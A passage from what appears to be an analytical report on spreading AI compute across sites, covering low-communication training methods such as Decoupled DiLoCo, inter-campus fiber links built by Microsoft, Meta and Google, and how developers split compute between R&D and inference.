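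That is 2,400 times less than the 6 petabits per second in the synchronous design. Exchanging data less often accounts for a factor of 24, compressing it for a factor of 4, and spreading the transfer over the whole step instead of 192 ms for the remaining factor of 25. WhiteFiber's 111-terabit test link could carry this traffic more than 40 times over. A 25 Gbps link would still be 100 times too slow, unless the sites trained alone for 2,400 steps at a time. For a model of this size, low-communication training would therefore need a fairly ordinary fiber network with dedicated capacity, rather than an extraordinary one.

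Applying updates late mixes slightly outdated information into each site's model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues avoid this by letting each site start the next round from its own latest parameters while the global average travels in the background. The site then applies its next update to that average. In their simplified analysis, this removes all waiting but doubles the upper limit on how far the copies can drift apart. They also tested versions in which random pairs of sites average their updates before continuing, which keeps the copies closer together but brings back some waiting. On models of up to about a billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and training progressed almost as well in the best cases.

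### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the sites in lockstep, so a slow or broken site can stop all the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that dependence. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own data without waiting for the rest. A central synchronizer holds the shared version of the model and does so little computing that it runs on ordinary processors (CPUs).

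After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received an update to each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for a minimum quorum, the smallest number of learners it needs to proceed. In most of Google's experiments that number was one. Left at that, the synchronizer would often merge the work of a single learner, so it also allows a grace window in which others can join. The window has to fit into the time left over:

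$$t_{\text{slack}} = \tau\,t_{\text{step}} - (t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{sync}}).$$

Google lets each exchange take $\tau = 2$ steps, or 10 seconds if a step lasts 5 seconds. If the quorum takes 1 second and the transfer takes 6, there are 3 seconds left. The synchronizer can use part of that time to include slower learners without delaying anyone.

The synchronizer then merges the fragments, giving each learner the weight

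$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}.$$

A learner that completes half as many steps with full batches gets half the weight. A learner that loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the weight, because its smaller batches also make its gradients less accurate. A learner that is down gets zero weight until it recovers, copies the current state from another learner, and rejoins.

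After the merge, the synchronizer takes the outer step and sends the new fragment to the learners. Each learner overwrites its old fragment when the new one arrives and continues training.

### Failures and mixed hardware

Google's researchers tested the method against simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful training. Ordinary data-parallel training has to stop after a failure, while "elastic" data-parallel training can continue with fewer chips.

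| Simulated chips | Ordinary data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips do as well as a single elastic system with 150,000, because a failure interrupts only one-eighth of the chips. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with ordinary data parallelism's 27%. A fairer comparison is with the elastic system's 58%, since developers can already train that way.

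The failure rate assumed in Google's simulation is also high. Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs implies that each chip fails about every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 chips do in the simulation, where the useful share is roughly 80% for elastic training and 96% for eight learners. Decoupling would still help, but by about half as much.

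The researchers simulated the million chips, but they trained real models using on the order of 1,000 chips. Whenever the simulation lost chips, they shrank the batch to match. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, both without failures and at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips. Elastic data parallelism gave 70.1% without failures and 69.7% with them. The two methods were also within a point of each other on image benchmarks.

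In runs without failures, quality also matched for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for two mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts result was less predictable because such models need a balanced load across their experts, and each learner can balance only its own load.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips at once. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation in speed. When every learner had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and a grace window (a brief wait for slower learners), that rose to 100%, and the model was equally good. Without the grace window, the average image score fell from 37.0% to 25.7%.

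A developer can also add spare chips partway through a run. The researchers started with four learners and temporarily raised the number to 16, keeping total computation fixed. Training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout. With data parallelism, the same additions cut training time by only 20%, and smaller additions slowed training, because moving the model to new chips and averaging gradients over greater distances took up the time gained. A company with idle chips at several sites could therefore add them to a run for a few hours at a time, whatever their generation.

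### Runs over slow links

Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. At 16 bits per value, sending one copy of that model takes 38 to 96 seconds. Douillard reports that training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, and that existing connections between data centers can provide this bandwidth. In a simulation with eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism.

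In *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands* (2026), Core Automation describes its own run, which covered a much greater distance. The company trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters some 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. Light in fiber needs at least 72 ms to travel that far. Sending the whole model at 16 bits per value over the 25 Gbps link takes about 20 seconds, nearly 300 times as long. Distance is therefore a minor obstacle once exchanges are rare. Epoch AI's hypothetical model is 2,250 times as large as Core Automation's, so every exchange over the same link would take proportionally longer.

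### How good the link has to be

Network operators design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time and to deliver every bit correctly. Reddy's November 2026 simulation measured how much of that reliability and accuracy a DiLoCo run needs. Four simulated sites sent their updates to a hub, which averaged them and sent back the result. In the 22,000-parameter neural network, sending updates at 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, and 4 bits raised it by 1.8%.

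The sites could also miss some exchanges. Missing 2% raised loss by 0.8%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the effect may be zero. Missing 10% raised loss by 2.4%. But tolerating downtime adds little capacity. At 1,000 km, a link designed for 98% availability carries only 6% more updates, a much smaller gain than sending fewer bits provides.

Small rounding errors can add up over a long run, so the versions slowly diverge if each site applies a rounded copy of the update while the hub applies the exact one. With 4-bit rounding, the loss penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. A few bits also have to arrive intact, namely those that encode the scale factor shared by each group of 32 values. When Reddy corrupted one in a million of these bits, a language model's training collapsed.

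Reddy trained that 70-million-parameter language model from scratch once, for 340 exchanges. One bit per value was enough for this early phase, but the same 1-bit code failed on the small network when training ran to completion. Google's experiments are better evidence for language models. In a 2-billion-parameter model, using 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, while using 2 bits raised it by 32%. Four or five bits therefore seem to be enough at small scale.

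### Distance from the frontier

The largest published low-communication runs are far smaller than frontier runs. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) put the largest models trained with DiLoCo and its variants at 10 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues (2026) described Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another.

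Training takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, so a model's size sets an upper limit on the computing in each run, which the table shows per trillion tokens. The last column assumes 30 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, and compares the result with the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that training Grok 4 took in 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Maximum FLOP per trillion tokens | Maximum share of Grok 4's FLOP with 30 trillion tokens |
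|---|---|---|---|
| Google's failure tests | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² | 1/560 |
| Largest DiLoCo-type models by 2025 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1/280 |
| Google's run across four regions | 12 billion | 7 × 10²² | 1/230 |
| Core Automation | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1/87 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1/39 |

Thirty trillion tokens is a generous assumption for models of this size. Google trained its 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's training compute. Core Automation's model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its actual training compute is also lower. Covenant-72B would have needed more than 1,100 trillion tokens to match Grok 4's compute, and frontier training runs have grown since Grok 4.

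Scale can be measured by chip count as well as model size. The Di-PS run used more than 10,000 chips, several times as many as Google's experiments, and shows that loosely connected clusters can keep that many busy. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether a model trained this way at frontier scale would be as good as one trained on a single campus.

### Model quality at larger scale

Google's results suggest that low-communication training preserves model quality better as runs get larger. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly worse than one trained with data parallelism after 26 billion tokens, but better after 1.3 trillion. Failures also waste more time in larger systems, so the developers with the largest runs have the most to gain from decoupling.

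The evidence for the first trend covers a narrow range of model sizes. Google compared models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, while frontier models have trillions, and it trained the largest on only 141 billion tokens. At this size, a method can match conventional training on standard benchmarks and still be a percent or two less efficient, which a developer would notice in a run costing billions of dollars.

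Acker and colleagues had much worse results when they used DiLoCo to train a 550-million-parameter model on eight GPUs, with exchanges every 100 steps. After pretraining, the model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, compared with 0.207 for a model trained with ordinary data-parallel training. The gap grew when they trained both models further to hold conversations and follow instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ordinary model answered 33% of the questions correctly and the DiLoCo model 25%, which is what guessing would give.

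Switching from DiLoCo to ordinary training after pretraining did not help. Acker and colleagues suspect that the copies of the model had developed incompatible internal representations, and that averaging the copies did lasting damage. But their DiLoCo model had a clearly higher loss at the end of pretraining, so it may have been too weak to benefit from the later stages, and they can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

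Douillard, Rush and colleagues favor the simpler one. They gave their 5-billion-parameter models the same further training and found no collapse. The Decoupled DiLoCo model solved 35% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 24% for the data-parallel model, and scored about the same on coding. It scored somewhat lower on a harder version of MMLU, 18.6% against 21.4%. They conclude that later training does not repair a weak pretrained model, so a low-communication method has to match data parallelism from the start. Their result is the better guide to large runs because their models were about nine times as large as the one Acker and colleagues used, and their method was newer.

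### The number and size of sites

Quality may also fall as the number of learners grows. Google's tests with a 2-billion-parameter model gave similar results for two, four and eight learners. The average image score fell from 37.6% with eight learners to 33.6% with 16, while text scores barely changed. The researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce this loss.

Part of the difficulty is that the learners' outer gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when the synchronizer averages them. The average of 16 gradients is about a quarter as long as each one. Google's merging method averages lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update at full length. With 16 learners, it raised the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%, so better merging can recover some of the loss. These tests used at most 16 learners.

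Each learner also has to hold the entire model. In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer data (Wojdyla 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). A 535-billion-parameter model needs almost 8 tebibytes, which would fill about 43 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, not counting activations. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would fill about 5,800 GPUs, or 81 racks. At the power per rack in that example, including cooling, a site would need at least 16 MW just to hold the model.

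Some researchers are trying to remove the need for each site to hold a full copy of the model. PulseAugur's *FoMoE system partitions LLM experts to enable distributed training* summarizes one such design, for mixture-of-experts models trained across weakly connected data centers. The system has sped up training in tests, but its benefits for models of up to 100 billion parameters are projections.

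For now, the limit on the number of learners matters more than memory. If a developer divided a 10 GW run among eight learners, each would need 1.25 GW on average, and even with 16, each would need 625 MW. Several campuses could form one learner if they had enough fiber between them to train in step. Otherwise, every site in the run would have to be about as large as the largest campuses of 2026. Hundreds of small sites could take part only if the methods worked with far more learners than anyone has shown to work for a large model.

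## What have companies built to link their campuses?

Microsoft, Meta and Google all have private networks that join AI data centers in separate buildings, and Microsoft's reaches from Georgia to Wisconsin. Meta trained Llama 4 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, but those sites were probably close together. When the companies announced the long-distance links, which are newer, they didn't name any model trained over them. The table lists the cases roughly from shortest to longest distance, with capacities in terabits or petabits per second (Tbps or Pbps).

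| Sites | Distance | Capacity between sites | Date | Model named as trained across them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prometheus buildings in Ohio | One business park | Not given | 2026 | None |
| Meta, buildings with over 100,000 GPUs in total | Probably under 17 km | A third to an eighth of the capacity inside a building | 2025 | Llama 4 |
| Google, data centers used for Gemini 2.5 | Nearby, according to Epoch AI | Not given | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 |
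| Google, clusters around Omaha and Columbus | One metropolitan area each | Not given | 2026 | None |
| Microsoft, two Fairwater sites near Atlanta | Nearby | 1 Pbps | 2025 | None |
| Microsoft, Atlanta and Wisconsin | About 1,100 km | Over 300 Tbps (estimate) | 2025 | None |
| Meta, pairs of regions | Hundreds of km planned | 16 to 48 Pbps | 2026 | None |
| Google, over a million TPUs at several sites | Not given | Not given | 2026 | None |

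### Buildings in one metropolitan area

Meta needs a network of this kind even within one town. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the company's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, as a mix of weatherproof tents, rented halls and ordinary data centers along the full length of a business park. Gas plants built for the project power the tents, and each group of six tents can start only when its plant does. The site's IT power grew from 76 MW in October 2025 to 471 MW at the end of August 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach 676 MW by the end of November. Another six tents have to wait for a plant that Epoch AI expects in 2028.

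Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes how an extra layer of large switches, which the company calls backend aggregation, joins the networks inside these buildings. A building's own network can typically carry about 4.5 times as much data as its connection to this layer, so chips in different buildings have to exchange data sparingly. For the longer links, Meta uses switches with enough memory to hold incoming data during congestion, which should reduce the packet losses that Scazzariello and colleagues simulated.

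Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings, up from 16,000 in one building for Llama 3. Li and colleagues report that 99% of the traffic between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Light travels 17 km through fiber in 85 microseconds, and the switches take up some of that time, so the buildings were probably less than 17 km apart. By Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, some or all of them could count as a single campus.

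### Campuses in one region

Google has trained across data centers since at least 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company trained Gemini Ultra on blocks of TPUs in several data centers. It split the model among the chips within each block and used data parallelism between blocks. Google found its ordinary network fast enough for synchronous training.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar design, with a training run spread over several data centers and using several blocks of 8,960 chips each. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the system could continue with fewer chips after losing tens of seconds. Previously it had to wait at least 10 minutes for replacement machines. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time overall, so Google lost little computing time by spreading out the run.

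But the Gemini Team doesn't say how far apart the data centers were, and a "data center" can be one of several buildings on a campus. Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 sites as buildings near each other. Google has shown that it can train a frontier model across several data centers, but not that it has trained one across distant campuses.

Google has groups of campuses that would suit such a run. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis that counts linked campuses as a single "AI supercomputer". Google's cluster around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, ranks first, and its cluster around Columbus, Ohio, is second. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus sites have more than 1 GW of capacity, about half of it for AI and the rest for other cloud services.

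New Carlisle ranks only fourth on that list, but Epoch AI, which counts each campus separately, had it as the first to reach 1 GW. Linking campuses can make compute look more concentrated because several large sites become one larger unit. The ranking doesn't show where Google trained any model.

In April 2026, Google announced a network that can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). At 134,000 TPUs per data center, a million-TPU cluster would need at least eight data centers. Google's newest training chips were not yet available to cloud customers at the time, so the announcement is evidence of what Google designed rather than of a completed run.

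Microsoft is linking nearby sites too. Its Fairwater data centers are large two-story buildings designed for AI, and the one in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, recorded at the Atlanta site, Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said that a second Fairwater under construction nearby would join the first on a one-petabit network. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimated that each Fairwater GPU building draws about 300 MW. Epoch AI's latest figure for Atlanta is 636 MW, about twice that, which suggests that both buildings are now running.

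### Campuses in different regions

Microsoft has also connected a site in Atlanta to its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, slightly farther than the sites in Nvidia's two-site test. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber that will eventually reach other Fairwater sites. Microsoft laid some of the fiber for the network and repurposed some it had acquired years earlier.

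Ontiveros and colleagues put the network's planned capacity at more than 300 Tbps, with room to grow beyond 10 Pbps. At the capacity per fiber that Epoch AI assumes, 300 Tbps would take only six fiber pairs and 10 Pbps about 200.

If 300 Tbps is available in each direction, Atlanta and Wisconsin could probably train a model like Llama 4 Behemoth synchronously. At 16 bits per value, the gradient for its 2 trillion parameters is 32 terabits, which the link could carry in 0.11 seconds. With 300,000 GB200 GPUs across the two sites (about as many as two Fairwater GPU buildings hold) running at 30% of peak, and DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would take 0.24 seconds of computing. Most of the exchange could therefore happen while the chips compute. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the same link would need 3.8 seconds for every 4.8 seconds of computing. Microsoft would have to expand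 the link as it adds chips.

Microsoft built the network for such runs. In the interview, chief executive Satya Nadella said the goal was to combine the computing power of several sites for one large training job. But Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported only in June 2026 that the company had finished its first Wisconsin data center. So for at least the first seven months, the link to the new campus was mainly a plan.

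The link is useful even if no model ever trains on both campuses at once. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the network as a way to move different kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to wherever chips are free. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* goes further and claims that pretraining typically stays at one site while the other stages move. That would be a sensible way to use the network, but the article, which the trade publication wrote partly with an AI model, cites no particular run as evidence.

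Meta plans links of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of regions, its term for groups of data centers in one area. That is about three to eight times the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's 10 GW example. Even if Meta's figures count both directions together, its smallest link would have more capacity than Epoch AI's. One of Meta's switches has up to 432 ports of 800 gigabits per second, so a 48 Pbps link would occupy every port on 139 of these switches at each end.

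Meta does not say how far apart those regions are. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reported in 2025 that the company planned to spread its AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues still treated links longer than 200 km as a future step and tested such links using up to 500 km of fiber on spools.

By October 2026 Meta had gone beyond testing and built regional backbones for distances too long for backend aggregation, according to Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) in *OCP Summit 2026*. They say Meta's new networking technology supports its latest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark. But that technology also includes switches and cooling used within one site, so the statement doesn't show that Meta trained either model across regions.

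OpenAI is the developer most likely to use Microsoft's long link. Microsoft lists it among the network's users, and Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft built both Fairwater campuses for OpenAI. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers before Fairwater Atlanta opened.

Anthropic and SpaceX have less need to link campuses for training runs of the sizes known so far. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has about eight times the capacity that xAI used to train Grok 4, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has even more. Either company could train a model on a single campus with much more compute than Grok 4 used, though both also need those chips for other work.

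### The case for replacing giant campuses

A company that can link its sites can take power wherever it is available. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, no site on the list could supply 1 GW, but 23 of them together could supply all 10. The best was a gas plant in Maryland with about 800 MW to spare. Smaller connections may also come sooner, since Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months.

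Transmission lines also limit the size of a campus. The highest-capacity American lines carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus powered by the grid would need more than one. A network of sites avoids this limit, and its owner can add more sites after the first ones are full.

The engineers who build these networks say they are needed because a single site can't support the largest training runs. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud division, said that training now needs more infrastructure than one or two data centers can provide. Microsoft says it put the second Fairwater so far from the first because of the availability of land and power. Li and colleagues go further, writing that power constraints prevent a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in synchronous training.

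A few locations can evidently supply enough power for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Abilene's estimated 1,019,000 H100e equal roughly 400,000 GB200 GPUs, and Microsoft says that one Fairwater site can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network. Power still constrains a company that can't get one of those locations, or that needs several times as many chips.

### The case for joining them

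So far, companies have mostly linked sites that are already among the largest in the world. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta rank fourth and fifth on Epoch AI's list. If Atlanta and the first 300 MW building in Wisconsin counted as one site, they would have about 940 MW and rank third, ahead of Abilene.

Microsoft also planned larger campuses alongside its network. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the Wisconsin campus to exceed 2 GW of IT power, and believe Microsoft designed two later buildings there with more than 600 MW each, twice the size of the first. These plans suggest that Microsoft does not see links as a substitute for large sites.

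When OpenAI needed more capacity quickly, it turned to a company that could build another giant campus faster. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft had planned to host OpenAI's $100 billion Stargate project in Wisconsin, but that slow construction helped Oracle win the contract for Abilene. Oracle broke ground in Abilene in May 2024 and began operations in September 2025, while the Wisconsin campus will not have all its transmission capacity until at least mid-2027. Microsoft may also have been reluctant to depend so heavily on one customer, so the episode is only partly evidence about links between campuses.

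The cost of a synchronous network also favors large sites. In a ring, every link has to carry a full gradient, however few chips the sites at either end have. Epoch AI's network would cost about $3.9 billion, or $170 million per site, including the transceivers that its estimate omits. That is less than 2% of the cost of the buildings and racks at the average site of 435 MW, but it would be about 14% at a 50 MW site. Low-communication training would make the links cheaper, but with today's limit on the number of learners, a very large run would still need large sites.

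On the evidence up to late 2026, companies use these links to connect giant campuses, not to replace them. The links can spread a single training run across sites without spreading compute across more owners. The companies building them each own several large campuses and have their own long-distance fiber. A smaller company could perhaps find 100 MW of spare power in ten places, but it would have to pay for a network that Microsoft can partly assemble from fiber it already has.

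The case that linked sites will replace large campuses could become stronger if good locations run out. Meta is already doing something similar on a small scale at Prometheus, where it fills tents and rented halls one by one as power becomes available, but Prometheus is still one of the five largest AI campuses in the world.

### Epoch AI's expectation and what companies built

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that companies would first build single sites of up to about a gigawatt. It made no firm prediction for between 1 and 10 GW, but thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites before turning to decentralized training. It expected them to prefer several linked sites only for training clusters above 10 GW, with each site between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

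The prediction about site size fits what companies built in 2026. The largest campus, Colossus 2, has 1.25 GW of IT power, or 1.5 to 1.9 GW with cooling and other overhead. The Fairwater sites are within the range Epoch AI expected for linked campuses.

Companies built the links much earlier than the 10 GW threshold suggests. Microsoft connected Atlanta and Wisconsin when the two sites together had at most a tenth of that power, and Meta designed its regional links before Prometheus reached 1 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI mentioned Microsoft's plans as a possible sign that linked sites had advantages. It may have underestimated how useful a link would be for work other than pretraining, and how early a company would want one, since fiber routes take time to arrange.

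A company may also build a link before its pretraining runs depend on it. Russinovich said in late 2025 that nobody had "really run into that problem yet", because earlier runs had been too small to need several regions. He thought Microsoft was now reaching the necessary scale, with campuses of hundreds of megawatts rather than 10 GW. If he is right, the point at which a company needs several regions depends less on the total size of a run than on how much power it can get at its best site.

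## Will running models, rather than training them, spread compute out?

Links between campuses matter when a training run is too large for any single site its developer can get. Most AI computing doesn't need such links. A company can answer its users' questions, and do much of its research, on separate groups of chips that don't exchange data with each other. If this work grows faster than final training runs, developers could move more of their compute to smaller, more scattered sites.

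### How developers divide their compute

Estimates of AI spending usually separate inference from research and development (R&D). R&D covers the final training runs for released models, as well as experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation, and unreleased models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference compute and about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Because OpenAI had spread the research expense over several years, Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the figure. It then added research and training together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

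To work out how much of this went into final runs, Epoch AI priced the released models. GPT-4.5 probably ran on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give roughly $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

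$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{P \times u \times 3600}\times p,$$

where $F$ is the total FLOP, $P$ is the chip's peak rate per second, $u$ is the share of that rate in productive use, and $p$ is the price per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, at 25% of their 16-bit peak and $2 an hour, would cost about $22 million.

By this method, final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about 7% of all its compute spending. Denain and Wu also applied it to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of the computation performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

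The table shows how four developers divided their compute spending between R&D and inference. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
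| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under $3 billion | Under 33% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Inference's share rose at OpenAI and apparently fell at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's sales were growing very quickly. The fall is uncertain because the two Anthropic figures come from different sources. Epoch AI derived the 2025 figure from press reports of the company's revenue and gross margin, and calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. The 2026 figure is based on the filing. Still, the newest evidence from a leading developer does not support the idea that serving customers is crowding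 out research.

Both kinds of spending can grow while their shares move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while R&D's share of its total compute spending fell from about three-quarters to a half. Anthropic's total compute spending grew even faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year.

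These categories describe what the computing is for, and much of R&D is inference. Labs run models to generate synthetic data and to assist with research, for example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The amount of computing that could run at scattered sites is therefore larger than the amount in the inference column.

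### How many chips a final run takes while it lasts

A final training run needs a larger site than its share of a year's spending suggests, because it lasts only a few months. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so at a steady growth rate it would have had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024. GPT-4.5 would then have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips during the run, although all the final runs together took only 7% of the year's compute spending.

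More recent training runs seem to use a smaller share of a developer's chips. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is a fifth of what Grok 4 took. About 39,000 H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit peak could do that much computing in 100 days. That many chips would be equal to less than 5% of the current capacity of New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses.

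The statement covers most Claude models and leaves open how large the biggest one was. But if a typical final run needs so little, experiments, reinforcement learning and inference must use most of a giant campus's capacity. Those are the kinds of work a developer could most easily move elsewhere.

### Why inference can run at small sites

Each request to a model is independent of the others. A developer can put one copy of the model in Texas and another in Ohio and send each user to whichever is free, without passing data between them. To serve more users, it adds copies. Pretraining can't be split into independent copies like this, because every chip in a synchronous run contributes to the same update.

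Running one copy of a model takes few chips. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the model and still have room for many conversations. Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would take up 72 terabytes, which fits in six racks. Four more racks would hold the conversations in progress, and all ten would draw about 2 MW including cooling. Training the same model would take 51,000 racks and 10 GW.

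The few racks that jointly run a model have to be close together. A model generates text one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. If half the layers were 1,000 km away, every token would need a round trip of at least 10 milliseconds. A 2,000-token answer, which takes 20 seconds at a typical 100 tokens per second, would then take at least 40 seconds.

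Small sites can also waste capacity. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve many conversations at once. A copy of the model with ten users therefore costs almost as much to run as a copy with a hundred. A developer with dozens of models, each with few users in a given region, would waste less capacity by serving them from a few sites. Using fewer sites also reduces the spare capacity needed for busy hours, although distant sites can share spare capacity if the developer redirects requests between them.

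Every additional site also needs a copy of the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would want to steal. A developer worried about theft has a reason to keep its best model at a few well-guarded sites, even if the model would run just as well at fifty.

### Network delay and the length of an answer

Placing servers near users, as companies often do to make websites respond faster, does little to speed up long answers from an AI model. Data takes about 43 milliseconds to make the round trip between the American coasts. At 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, so the distance adds 0.2%. If the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the answer takes more than three minutes and the distance adds 0.02%. Even 14,500 km of fiber, the distance between Core Automation's two clusters, would add only about 0.7% to the 20-second answer.

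An agent that works on a user's computer makes more network round trips. It might run a command there, wait for the result, and decide what to do next. With 200 such exchanges in an hour-long task, a coast-to-coast connection would add 8.6 seconds, again about 0.2% of the task's time.

Delay matters more for short responses. People in conversation usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second, and a 43-millisecond delay is about a fifth of that time. Delay also matters in a code editor that suggests the next 20 tokens as a programmer types, because generating them takes only 0.2 seconds. A company might want to run conversational and code-suggestion services in several regions, but small, fast models can often handle them, and each region needs only a modest site.

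For most uses, a developer can choose its inference sites by the price and availability of power. It can rent a few megawatts in each of fifty cities or serve all of North America from Abilene. Some governments want computing for their citizens to stay within their borders, which is a stronger reason to spread it out than network delay.

### Reinforcement learning at remote sites

Reinforcement learning, one part of training, also uses inference to generate attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The new version then starts on the next tasks. Different sites can generate attempts without exchanging anything with each other.

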